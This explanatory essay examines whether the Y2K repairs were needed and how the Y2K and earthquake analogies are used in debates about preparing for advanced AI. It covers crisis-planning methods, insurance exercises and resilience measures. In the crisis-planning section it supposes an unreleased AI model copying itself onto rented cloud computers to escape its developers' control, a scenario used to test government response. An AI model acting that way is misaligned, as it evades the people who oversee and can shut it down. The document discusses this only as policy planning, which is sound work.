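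Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer, led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K work for several years in the 1990s. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes several related faults that repair teams had to look for. The clock chip in many personal computers counted only the last two digits of the year and stored the century separately, normally as 19. After midnight on 31 December 1999, such a machine would start up with the year 1900, which its operating system did not accept, so the date jumped to 1980. On many machines the owner only had to set the date once by hand. Some models from 1994 and 1995 could not handle any year after 1999, and their owners had to replace the start-up software or the whole computer.

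Some programs also handled leap years incorrectly. A year divisible by 4 is a leap year unless it is divisible by 100, but years divisible by 400 are still leap years, so 2000 had a 29 February. Programmers who knew only the first rule got 2000 right by luck, while those who knew only the first two got it wrong. Other programmers had used "99" to mark the last record in a file, or "00" to mark a record to ignore, and their programs would mistake real dates for these codes.

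### Repairs and tests

The two main repairs were four-digit years and a rule for guessing the century from a two-digit year (called windowing). Both required organisations that exchanged data to agree with each other. Suppose a supplier's program places years below 20 in the 2000s, and its customer's program places years below 30 there. Both programs read "05" as 2005, but the supplier's reads "25" as 1925 and the customer's reads it as 2025.

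Many companies replaced their old systems instead of repairing them. Thomas says consultants often recommended this because it earned them more. Companies then added new features, the projects ran late, and managers cut testing short to meet the deadline. Thomas was an expert witness in a case about an Australian utility whose hasty replacement left it unable to issue accurate bills. It ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it.

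The cheapest measure was to set a computer's clock back to an earlier year, which kept the machine running but left the fault in place. According to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, most fixes outside the United States were temporary rollbacks of this kind.

Engineers tested a system by setting its clock to the last minutes of 1999 and watching it pass midnight. When the organisers of London's Millennium Dome tried this, so many errors appeared that they scrolled off the screen before anyone could read them.

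### What the work cost

Nobody kept a common set of accounts. The table shows estimates that the Senate committee collected and one from the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000). The center coordinated national efforts with sponsorship from the United Nations and the World Bank. IDC is a market research company.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | US government and business | $100 billion |
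| IDC | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner | United States | $150–225 billion |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | Private companies worldwide | $200 billion |
| IDC | World | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |

Thomas puts the worldwide cost of Y2K at $300 billion to $500 billion but admits that the evidence is poor. Many organisations estimated their costs by multiplying their lines of program code by a dollar. The totals also include equipment that companies would have bought anyway a year or two later.

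The cost to each organisation was more modest. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) reports that repairs usually cost a company less than 1% of its operating revenue, a figure Umpleby heard at a conference of Y2K managers in January 2000. According to Guenier's *Y2K aftermath*, Britain's 100 largest businesses spent an average of £20 million a year each, or about £6 billion between them over three years, out of a national total above £20 billion. Guenier's organisation, Taskforce 2000, had campaigned for the repairs.

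### The faults that testing found

Thomas makes the best-informed case that the work was necessary. He also had a stake in it, because his firm, Deloitte, sold Y2K services, and some of his examples come from his own consultants. His strongest evidence comes from companies that turned their clocks forward. In mid-1997 Chrysler shut its Sterling Heights assembly plant and set the clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system locked up, so nobody could get in or out. The machines that recorded working hours also failed, so the company could not have paid its staff. When a Swedish nuclear operator tried the same test in 1998, the reactor's computers could not recognise the date and shut the reactor down.

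Some faults caused trouble before 2000. About a tenth of the machines that read Visa cards could not handle cards expiring after 1999, and Visa asked its banks to temporarily stop issuing such cards.

The food company Kraft tested 832 programmable controllers, the small computers that run factory machinery. Only 83 used dates, and 4% of those, about three, had a fault that mattered in 2000. Kraft still treated every controller as critical, because it had to destroy any food it could not confirm had been cooked properly.

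Whether such a search was worthwhile depends on what a failure would have cost. If each check had cost $500, an invented figure, Kraft would have spent $416,000 to find three faults, or about $139,000 for each. The search would have been worthwhile only if an unplanned stop on a production line cost more than that.

Controllers like Kraft's are embedded systems, computers built into other equipment, and much of the alarm was about these systems. A British government report counted about 7 billion embedded systems distributed worldwide in 1996. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, test results pointed to 0.001%. At those rates, the expected number of failures among the 7 billion would have fallen from at least 140 million to about 70,000.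 A "failure" often meant only that a machine printed the wrong date in a log.

The faults that remained in 2000 were mostly trivial. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years. The worst known case was in Britain, where a computer system used by nine hospitals began to get pregnant women's dates of birth wrong in January 2000. Because the chance of Down's syndrome rises with the mother's age, the system wrongly placed more than 150 women in the low-risk group, and they were told they needed no further tests. The fault was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

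The hospital case matters because fix on failure works only if somebody notices the failure. People notice a jammed ticket machine, but they may miss a wrong number that looks plausible, just as someone whose code has been broken may never find out.

### The case for fix on failure

John Quiggin, an Australian economist, had argued in newspaper columns since 1998 that the programme was excessive, so he too had a position to defend. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2004) accepts that a few critical systems needed repair in advance, but argues that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted and that organisations should have fixed their other systems only after they failed.

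His case starts from the ordinary unreliability of computers. Offices already knew how to cope when a payroll run went wrong, and engineers had built the most dangerous equipment to fail safely. Railway crossing barriers, for instance, drop when the power goes off. Embedded systems were unlikely to depend on the right date, because any that did would fail as soon as a battery change reset the clock.

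Quiggin also thought events in 1999 had already shown that the danger was small. Gartner, a consultancy that had helped spread concern about Y2K, estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, 10% on 1 January 2000 and 55% later in 2000. By that estimate, 2000 would have had about twice as many failures as 1999. Since nobody had reported a critical system failure in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate of the number in 2000 was zero.

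That goes a little too far. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 had been three, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none, and Gartner's proportions would then imply five or six in 2000. Programmers had also repaired first the systems that would fail first, so the quiet year was partly their doing. Still, 1999 was good evidence against hundreds of critical failures, since many badly prepared organisations also got through it. One visible breakdown came in the last days of December, when card machines that looked four working days ahead began rejecting cards in British shops. Retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales.

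Thomas's main objection to fixing systems only after they failed is that Y2K could have made very many fail at once. A company can fix its payroll program in a few days if programmers are free, but not if every other company is looking for programmers in the same week. Gartner's estimate that only a tenth of failures would fall on 1 January weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. Fix on failure was a safe policy for one small firm, but a riskier one if the whole economy relied on it.

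### A survey made before the date

Anderson's work at Cambridge is especially useful because he published it on 11 December 1999, before anyone knew the outcome. He had taken the threat seriously at first. In 1996 he bought a secluded house with a well and a wood-fired stove, partly because he feared that the bug might cause civil unrest. In July 1998 he told colleagues that there was a 5% chance of serious national disruption and only a 20% chance of no measurable damage to the economy.

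The university asked more than 150 departments, colleges and institutes to list their systems and either test them or check with the makers. The work of these units included treating patients, running particle accelerators, serving meals and flying aircraft. Most of their systems were fine. Staff could correct most of the faulty ones by resetting the date, and a few produced wrong dates that nobody used. Manufacturers had supplied fixes for the expensive equipment, such as scanners. The university had to replace the remaining faulty systems, including two door-entry systems and three burglar alarms.

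Anderson concluded that none of the faults would have seriously affected the university's operations, even if staff had ignored them until January. When an electronic door lock fails, someone can fit a metal one in half an hour. The same kind of fault had trapped people in Chrysler's plant, so the harm depended greatly on whether there was an easy workaround. He thought the average small business owner who had done nothing was "acting quite rationally".

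Anderson's findings support Quiggin's view of small and medium organisations, but they are much weaker evidence about banks, telephone networks or equipment makers. The scanners would have failed if their makers had also waited. Anderson still thought a large company might collapse because it had not fixed its central systems in time, but none did.

He also found waste unrelated to the size of the danger. Hundreds of British hospitals and laboratories wrote separately to the same suppliers and received the same evasive letters from the suppliers' lawyers. The government body responsible for medical devices had refused to run a shared register of test results, saying it could not check the information.

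### Why Italy was quiet

In September 1999 a US Senate panel feared breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy, among other places, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. Italy's official Y2K body had first met only that February, and its head estimated that 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Eastern European countries had done less to prepare. None of these countries suffered serious disruption, though Italian court computers got some prisoners' dates wrong by 100 years.

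Quiggin regards this as the best evidence that the English-speaking countries overspent. Defenders of the repairs have offered several explanations, which differ in strength.

One explanation is that these countries depended less on computers. This may be true of very poor countries, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy, a rich industrial country. He adds that if the usual account of the fault was right, places with old mainframes should have suffered most.

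A better explanation is that countries benefited from repairs made by others. Umpleby reports that only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that balance loads in power grids, pipelines and water networks, so a repair by one of them could help many countries. Multinational companies also worked with local utilities to protect their own factories. When Italy's coordinator began asking key utilities about their readiness, they told him they had already fixed the problem. According to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, a newspaper report from early 2000, Motorola paid for extra support for paging and radio networks in Italy over the New Year.

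Late starters also paid less. Repairs cost an estimated $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, but automatic tools eventually cut this to a few cents, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center. Repairing a 500,000-line accounting program would have cost $750,000 at $1.50 a line and $25,000 at five cents. Analysts did not expect late starters to catch up so fast. When the center forecast in 1999 that Italy and Spain would be ready, one analyst called the forecast "ridiculous" in Computerworld's *Report Y2K glitches likely impact limited*.

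Italy had spent more on Y2K than its reputation suggests. IDC estimated its 1999 spending at $2.5 billion. Thomas quotes this as $97 per telephone line, since the number of lines roughly indicates how many digital systems a country had. The American figure that year was $195 per line. The gap over the whole period was probably wider, because the United States had started years earlier. If the United States spent $100 billion in all, its total was about $580 per line.

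Quiggin answers that if borrowed fixes were enough for Italy, Australia could have borrowed them too. This is a good argument against Australia's spending, which the government put at A$12 billion. It is a weaker argument against spending worldwide, because the countries that went first had to find the faults and write the tools before others could borrow them.

Defenders of the repairs also reply that many faults went unreported. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem noted that companies and governments had no reason to publicise their failures. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the international centre, although news agencies had found many in those countries. But unreported faults support the critics at least as much as the defenders, because a fault that a company can repair before its customers notice is the kind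 that suits fix on failure. The US government's own final report said that most small businesses' problems could be fixed without inconveniencing anyone.

IDC came closest to estimating the waste. It surveyed 10,000 organisations in 17 countries and used Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam as a guide to what would have happened with less preparation. It concluded that the world had overspent by $66 billion to $76 billion, according to Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug ‘hype tax’, claim researchers*. That is between a fifth and a quarter of IDC's figure for total worldwide spending, so even by this estimate most of the money was not wasted. The estimate is shaky, though, because those three countries used computers much less than the United States or Sweden did.

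### The comparison nobody made

Researchers could settle most of the argument if they could compare two groups of similar organisations that ran the same kinds of software, where only one group had repaired it in advance. They could count the faults in each group, add up the cost of lost service and late repairs, and compare the difference in cost with the cost of the early repairs. They would also have to record any fixes that suppliers had made for the unrepaired group, because those were Y2K repairs too.

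In a simpler test, a single company could have kept a copy of its old program, fed it the real transactions of January 2000 and recorded what broke. This would have shown how many faults the repairs had prevented, though not how failures might spread from one company to another.

Defenders often compare Y2K spending with fire insurance. Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, said that complaining afterwards was like regretting a fire premium because the house had not burned down (Barton, *Y2K 'hype' cost billions say researchers*). He is right that a sensible precaution can turn out to be unnecessary. But insurance does not affect whether a house burns, whereas Y2K repairs could affect whether a program failed. A company that still had its old program could have tested whether it would have failed without the repairs, and the result would have helped to decide how much to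 spend on the next similar problem.

Few people wanted to know whether the repairs had been needed. Australia's government published a 17-page report that did not compare costs and benefits, and the main American report was not much better. Companies had kept even their readiness data private for fear of lawsuits and of losing business to competitors. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, and the international centre planned to close the next day. The people best placed to evaluate the repairs had also run the programmes, and their critics had no access to the data. In *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the event, Quiggin says that hardly anyone has published serious peer-reviewed research on the costs and benefits.

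Quiggin agrees that large organisations had to repair systems that relied on correct dates, and he calls that effort a success from their programmers' point of view. He objects to the checks that the same campaign pressed on schools, small firms and offices, which extended even to microwave ovens. In a comment on Quiggin's essay, a software engineer who had worked on medical laboratory systems replied that samples perish, so a laboratory cannot simply catch up after a breakdown.

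Both sides could therefore be right about different systems. Most systems may have needed no repairs, while much of the money may have gone to the few large ones that did. Britain's 100 largest companies accounted for up to 30% of national Y2K spending, but no published breakdown of the rest shows how much went to systems that needed no repairs.

The date of the evidence also limits how much anyone could have saved. Quiggin thinks the information available in early 1999 justified switching to fix on failure. IDC estimated that the United States spent $34 billion of its $134 billion total in 1999. Even if all of that was unnecessary, about three-quarters of the money was spent in other years. To show that most of the spending was a mistake when people made it, a critic needs evidence from 1997 or 1998, when engineers still expected embedded chips to fail in large numbers. Insurers were uncertain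 too, and Guenier says they refused to cover Y2K losses except on nearly impossible terms.

### The preparedness paradox

The preparedness paradox is that successful preparation makes a danger look as if it had never been serious. In an article that Gulf Times reprinted, Thomas wrote of his anger at people who thought that "because we succeeded, the threat was not serious". John Koskinen, who ran the US government's Y2K effort, flew to New York on the last evening of 1999 to show his confidence in the repairs. He told Uenuma (2019), in *20 Years Later, the Y2K Bug Seems Like a Joke*, that he would not have flown if nobody had done anything.

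The paradox can also protect a wasteful programme, because its managers would say "nothing happened because we prepared" whether or not it was true. After the date passed, officials added that the programme had benefited even countries that did not prepare. No result could then count against the spending. Officials could take failures as evidence that governments should have spent more, calm in a prepared country as evidence that the repairs had worked, and calm in an unprepared one as evidence that the benefits had spread.

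An example with invented numbers shows which observations help determine whether Y2K was a serious danger. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the danger was serious or slight. If it was slight, the date would pass calmly 98% of the time in any country, prepared or not. If it was serious, the date would pass calmly 90% of the time in a prepared country and 10% of the time in an unprepared one.

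| What the person sees | Chance of this if the danger was serious | Chance if it was slight | Belief afterwards that it was serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm in a prepared country | 90% | 98% | 48% |
| Calm in an unprepared country | 10% | 98% | 9% |
| Calm in a country with a 70% chance of having quietly prepared | 66% | 98% | 40% |

Calm in the United States hardly changes the person's opinion, which began at 50%. Calm in Italy would change it a great deal if Italy had really done nothing, but only a little if the utilities had probably made their repairs without telling the government. Settling the argument about Italy therefore requires records of what each utility fixed and when, rather than general claims that help from abroad must have reached Italy or could not have.

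### Why this danger got the money

*A precautionary tale* (Phillimore and Davison, 2002) describes Y2K as an unexpected case of the precautionary principle, since people acted before they knew how large the danger was. Yet the governments and companies that spent freely on Y2K routinely opposed precautionary policies on environmental problems such as global warming.

According to Slate, Phillimore and Davison give the deadline as one reason the repairs were made. The work had to finish by 1 January 2000, and then the problem would be over. A manager in 1997 could expect to be in the same job, or at least the same career, when the date arrived. The costs also fell on the people who would benefit. A bank that repaired its ledger protected its own business, whereas a country that cuts its carbon emissions bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone else.

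Auditors also put pressure on companies. By 1997 most audit firms had told their clients that they would need proof that critical systems would work through 2000 before the auditors could approve the accounts in the normal way. This forced directors who had ignored their programmers for years to take the problem seriously. Companies also paid for the work from their own budgets, so it did not depend on support from voters, who Healy and Malhotra found do little to reward spending on preparedness.

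Quiggin offers a less flattering explanation. A manager who recommended fixing systems only after they failed would get little credit if this saved money and most of the blame if something broke. One who recommended full repairs could never be proved wrong, because if nothing broke, the repairs would seem to have worked. Quiggin thinks fear of lawsuits made this worse in English-speaking countries. Jurors could easily understand the fault, and a complete repair was possible, so a company that had not made one would have had little defence.

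The spending figures only partly support the claim about lawsuits. Sweden, which has a different legal tradition, ranked highest of 50 countries on the international centre's index of spending, at $318 compared with $2 in Bulgaria. The index adjusts for the number of automated systems. Some analysts also estimated that Denmark and the Netherlands spent about as much per person as the United States. Heavy dependence on computers explains these cases better than fear of juries does, though Swedish managers may have worried about blame as much as American managers did.

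## How the analogy is used in arguments about AI

People still dispute whether the Y2K repairs were needed, so some writers on artificial intelligence treat Y2K as a false alarm, while others treat it as proof that a large effort can prevent a disaster. The earthquake analogy can support the argument that a distant danger still deserves preparation, but also the argument that people can live with the risk of catastrophe and keep building.

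### Distance as an excuse

In a 2013 online discussion, when advanced AI seemed decades away, people worried about it looked for past examples of preparing for a distant catastrophe. They considered Y2K, California's building rules and the bunkers that communist Albania built in case the United States or the Soviet Union invaded. One participant doubted that building rules were comparable, because large earthquakes had already struck California and nothing like an AI catastrophe had ever happened. Another leaned towards "fix on failure" for Y2K, meaning repairing systems only after they failed. One participant estimated that the Albanian bunkers cost twice as much as France's Maginot Line, and no invasion came. The bunkers show that a government can spend enormous sums on a remote danger, but they are weak evidence that it should.

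The argument for preparing for advanced AI follows the same five steps as the earthquake argument. Like Yudkowsky's story of the approaching spaceship, it depends on the premise that useful work can be done now and will take longer than the warning period.

Since then the expected dates have moved much closer. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that some experts expect AGI within this decade. In late 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus was July 2033, with a long tail of later dates. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that AI more capable than leading human experts might be only one or two years away, though it could take much longer.

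Fewer people therefore use AGI's distance as an excuse not to prepare, so rebutting that excuse matters less. The harder problem now is that some preparations may take too long. If the median forecast is right, a ten-year programme that starts in December 2026 has less than an even chance of finishing before AGI arrives. Shorter timelines strengthen the case for measures that a government can complete in a year or two and weaken the case for slow ones. The forum post *The Need for Crisis Preparedness as an Arm of AI Governance* reflects this change. It draws a comparison with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, where a lack of preparation multiplied the harm, and warns that the time left to prepare is shrinking.

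### Prepare and keep building

OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Anthropic has been expanding its offices there despite the earthquake forecasts. The pseudonymous blogger elmerdata, who grew up in the area, thinks the AI industry treats its own technology the way Californians treat earthquakes. Californians acknowledge the danger, quantify it, strengthen what they can and go on with their lives, as when the World Series resumed in San Francisco ten days after the 1989 earthquake. AI developers similarly test their models for dangerous abilities, add safeguards and build more capable models.

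Some people use the earthquake analogy to argue that admitting AI is dangerous doesn't oblige anyone to stop developing it. This assumes that stopping is impossible or would do more harm than the danger itself. The assumption is true for earthquakes, because nobody can stop a fault from slipping and abandoning northern California would be a far greater loss than the next earthquake. For AI it is disputed, and elmerdata rejects it, arguing that the developers themselves create the hazard.

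elmerdata traces a second habit to venture capital. Ilya Strebulaev and Alex Dang, writing from Stanford's business school, describe investors who turn down more than 100 deals for every one they fund and expect most of those they fund to fail. This works because an investor can lose only the money invested and can try again with another company. Earthquake country also gets another try, since San Francisco rebuilt after 1906 and again after 1989. A disaster that left nobody to rebuild would break both habits.

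elmerdata treats the other side fairly, granting that San Francisco became safer because people stayed and built better, and that a more cautious culture would have its own victims, such as patients who never receive a medicine that nobody developed. elmerdata also concedes that no evidence shows that earthquakes shaped the industry's attitude to AI, and that competition probably explains more of it. A researcher may believe the danger is real and still conclude that stopping alone would achieve nothing, because someone else would build the system. elmerdata answers that governments deal with such situations collectively, through arms treaties or rules on how much capital banks must hold.

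The essay claims that the industry would behave the same whether the chance of catastrophe were 0.38% or 10%. Nobody has tested this. There is some evidence that developers respond to abilities a model has already demonstrated. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) reports that leading AI companies put tighter restrictions on their own models after Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos. But a response to an existing ability is little evidence of how the companies treat a probability.

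### Y2K as a false alarm

Some commentators see Y2K as a case in which experts predicted disaster, the public paid and nothing happened, and they expect the same of AI. Their argument assumes that the danger in 2000 was slight and that the warnings about AI are mistaken for similar reasons. The record of the Y2K repairs only partly supports the first assumption.

People on both the left and the right compare AI fears to Y2K. Writing from the left, Willies (2026) accepts in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids* that the bug was real, but thinks that fear produced a spending frenzy that corporations are repeating with AI. Writing from the right, Strom (2026) suggests in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID* that someone planned the panic in advance, though he admits he has no direct proof. In a second column published the same day, *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, Strom (2026)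 says the motive is that AI companies want a cartel to protect them from financial collapse.

Suspecting people's motives is a reason to check their warning, but it doesn't show that the warning is false. Y2K consultants also profited from alarm, but the fault in the British hospital computers was real. Strom goes on to describe an AI danger he takes seriously, which is that whoever decides what a model may say could control information.

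*The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective* (Smith, 2026), a column for RealClearWire, has the subheading "The nation needs to modernize, but safely". The false-alarm reading and the Californian reading are compatible here, because someone who thinks a danger is exaggerated has little reason to stop building.

In *Do I Worry about AI?*, Noll (2026) lists Y2K with the internet, search engines, virtual reality and the metaverse as things that people expected to change everything. The list doesn't help his case much, since the internet and search engines did change a great deal.

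The political scientist John Mueller makes the most developed argument of this kind, though he does not mention Y2K. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) collects a century of failed prophecies. After the First World War, a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. The Cold War ended with almost no fighting. Mueller thinks people then became alarmed about Japan, China and terrorism before turning to AI.

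Mueller's examples count heavily against people who were certain of catastrophe, but much less against the forecast he is criticising, a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade. Mueller sees this and complains that if humanity survives, the alarmists will be able to say that they were 90% right. Someone who thinks that forecast and no danger at all are equally likely should lower their belief in the danger only from 50% to about 47% after one quiet decade, and to about 32% after seven. The forecast is hard to refute by waiting, but that doesn't make it wrong.

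Mueller also quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial's claim that societies can restrain a dangerous innovation once they decide to. If that is why nuclear war never came, predictions of it failed partly because people acted on the danger. The same doubt applies to the examples in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The paper cites a 1964 prediction of an age of famine and early-1970s claims that the planet could not sustain 4 billion people. The planet now has 8 billion people, but higher-yielding crops helped to feed them.

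### Y2K as proof that a large effort works

Other writers see the uneventful start of 2000 as a success that could be repeated. *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, an essay on an AI discussion forum, bases its case on Martyn Thomas's account of the Y2K repairs. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The essay's author, who works on software maintenance, gives humanity a failing grade for its response to Covid-19 but regards Y2K as a case in which countries recognised a shared danger and fixed it in time. The author argues that they could do the same for AGI.

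This inference depends on AGI sharing the features that made the Y2K repairs possible, and the essay's readers doubted that it does. One thought the decisive advantage was that anyone could test an unrepaired computer by changing its date. Another noted that companies had about three years to fit the work into their budgets, whereas governments had about three weeks to decide on lockdowns.

In *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, published in late 2023, the newspaper columnist Peggy Noonan argues that AI deserves the attention and mobilisation that Y2K got, though she is unsure how serious the original danger was. She writes that remedies "may have saved the day" in 2000. She also borrows an acquaintance's idea that the century has been a reverse Y2K, in which people braced for a computer disaster that didn't come, then ignored the gradual harm done by social media. Her argument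 depends on whether AI is dangerous, not on whether the bug was, so the precedent adds little evidence beyond showing that the public can pay attention.

John Koskinen, who ran the American Y2K effort, draws more limited lessons, which he offers to leaders facing a similar challenge across society "with an immutable deadline" (Koskinen 2020). He puts coordination first. His council included the independent regulators, who normally prefer to be left alone. AGI has no immutable deadline, though forecasters can give a median date for its arrival, so his advice about coordination transfers to AI more easily than the pressure that made people follow it.

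In *New Initials, Old Issues* (2026), the historian Zachary Loeb also considers Y2K a challenge that people met, but he draws a different lesson from it. He traces the fault to technical standards of 1968 and 1971 that let programmers save expensive memory by writing years with two digits. The programmer Robert Bemer warned about two-digit years in 1971 and again in 1979, but the US House of Representatives did not hold its first hearing on the problem until 1996. Loeb thinks people should worry less about AI ending the world and more about what happens when banks, telephone networks and the oil industry come to depend on it. People who refuse to use AI may still depend on choices that its builders are making now.

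The 25-year delay also makes Y2K weaker evidence for starting early. Governments ignored the problem for most of the time available and still finished, because the date was fixed, the remedy was known and repairs became cheaper as the work went on. Y2K is better evidence that a late, intense effort can succeed under those conditions.

### Planning without a forecast

Some researchers borrow institutions from disaster planning without relying on Y2K or the San Andreas Fault as a precedent. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, start from the usual government practice of ranking dangers by likelihood and impact and preparing for the worst of them. Britain ranked an influenza pandemic first from 2008 to 2020. Covid-19 was a different disease, and the plans had not anticipated that people without symptoms could pass it on.

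By their account, Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks with a yearly chance below 1 in 100,000. Their sources for these limits date from 2018 and 2021, so the rules may have changed. The table converts some of the catastrophe estimates into average yearly chances to show which ones the second limit would exclude.

| Estimate | Average yearly chance | Compared with 1 in 100,000 |
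|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe from AI, 10% in a century | 1 in 950 | about 100 times higher |
| Tournament specialists, extinction from AI, 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | about 40 times higher |
| Superforecasters, extinction from AI, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | about 5 times higher |
| Ord, asteroid or comet, 1 in a million in a century | 1 in 100 million | 1,000 times lower |

Even the superforecasters' estimate passes the likelihood test. The two-year limit does more to exclude AI, because anyone who expects the danger in the 2030s would have to leave it out until shortly before it arrived. California, by contrast, plans for an earthquake that may be 30 years away.

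Mengesha and colleagues propose asking what a government could do if a given crisis happened today. Suppose an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials can work out who would detect the copying, which agency would take charge and what legal powers they would need to shut the model down, without knowing how likely the event is.

In the first of the method's three stages, planners write a varied set of scenarios. For each of four kinds of threat (loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack), they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and look for a scenario that fits each combination. This helps prevent the list from focusing on whichever threat is getting the most attention. For example, 12 of the 15 national scenarios that American emergency planners once used concerned terrorism.

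Planners then list what a government might need to be able to do, such as cutting off computing power, and rate each ability against each scenario. They ask whether it would help, whether officials could improvise it in time, whether anything else could replace it, and how much harm using it would cause. Finally they choose a rule for setting priorities. A cautious government might favour abilities that help in many scenarios and rarely do damage, while another might prepare only for the worst cases.

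In a pilot, the research team rated 13 of 65 abilities and judged that officials could not improvise 12 of them and would have to prepare them in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 at once, so one missing ability could make the others useless. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ranking rules. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend two cheap steps now: naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis, and checking that officials already have working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators.

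The ratings are the team's own guesses about crises that have never happened, and nobody rated any ability more than twice. By contrast, an engineer who says that a weak ground floor needs bracing can point to collapsed buildings. The method also doesn't fully avoid probabilities. It gives every scenario equal weight, so whoever writes the list of scenarios influences the result. The team acknowledges that the method identifies what a government should be able to do but not how much to spend or when to start.

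### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his co-authors would use terrorism insurance as a model for AI. Insurers normally price a risk from past losses, and after the attacks of September 2001 many people thought terrorism was uninsurable. In 2002 Congress created a programme under which the government pays most of the losses from an attack above a certain size and, in many cases, later recovers the money through surcharges on premiums.

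Since 2016 the US Treasury has also run a yearly exercise, known as a data call, in which it describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what they would have to pay. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The insurers receive exact coordinates and estimate the property damage, the wider economic losses and the disability claims. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. The whole programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

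Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI disasters. They expect it to produce figures for events that have no historical record and to train insurers and officials to think about such events together. They also address the objection that an AI catastrophe might be global and set off others. They argue that a biological attack or a collapse of computer networks would cause kinds of damage that insurers already know how to estimate, whether or not AI was the cause.

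They also expect the discipline of underwriting to calm exaggerated fears, but the terrorism exercise supports this only weakly. The exercise covers the cost of a described event but not its likelihood, and without a likelihood, a large cost estimate could spread alarm as easily as calm it. The theoretical work in Carpenter and colleagues' earlier paper has underwriters estimate likelihood too, so an AI version of the exercise would also need that estimate, which is harder to make than the cost estimate.

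Insurers may be reluctant both to estimate the risk and to cover it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers withdrawing from AI and proposes government measures to build an insurance market. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that the leading AI companies insure one another. Because their own money would be at stake, they would have a reason to enforce safety standards and examine each other's accidents.

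### Backups and resilience

Tegan Maharaj, a machine-learning researcher with a background in ecology, assumes that some AI disasters will happen. Maharaj (2025), in *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, proposes measures that households, companies and countries could all adopt:

- places, both physical and online, that are free of AI
- more varied people in positions of power, to guard against groupthink
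- people who can take over any task that an AI system does
- off switches
- local control of resources, with spare capacity
- warning systems, drills and quarantine procedures

The order matters because Maharaj thinks off switches will not work without the first three measures. If a hospital or a bank has no other way to operate, switching off its AI will be so disruptive that nobody will do it. She also chose measures that are unlikely to do harm themselves. She worries that some research on making AI safe also makes it more capable.

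In her short talk, she gave no costs or evidence that the measures work. Keeping trained people ready to replace a machine could be expensive, because the saving from the machine comes largely from not employing them. Like the cheaper kinds of earthquake preparation, though, a working backup helps no matter what caused the failure.

Narayanan and Kapoor are much less alarmed about AI and reject forecasts of extinction as a basis for policy, but they recommend similar measures. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as earlier technologies did. They argue, as elmerdata summarises it, that companies will want a system to prove reliable in minor tasks before they trust it with major ones. They favour resilience, meaning improving society's ability to cope with unpredictable harms. They recommend reporting AI accidents, protecting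 whistleblowers, building technical expertise in government and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. They oppose confining advanced AI to a few trusted companies, because a failure at one of them could affect everyone.

A government could make most of these preparations without deciding who is right about extinction. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, the only abilities needed in the existential scenarios but not in the less severe ones were powers to contain computing, models, their use and the infrastructure they run on. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep AI under control without such drastic intervention. Whether to build those powers therefore depends on how likely the worst cases are.

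## Where the analogy fails

People draw opposite conclusions about AI from earthquakes and Y2K partly because they focus on different similarities. An argument by analogy predicts that a case will turn out like a similar one whose outcome is known. The similarity supports the prediction only if it involves what caused the outcome. If a house came through an earthquake undamaged, the neighbours have some reason for confidence if their house has the same steel frame, but not if it only has the same paint. One difference can also outweigh many similarities, for instance if the welds in the neighbours' frame are cracked.

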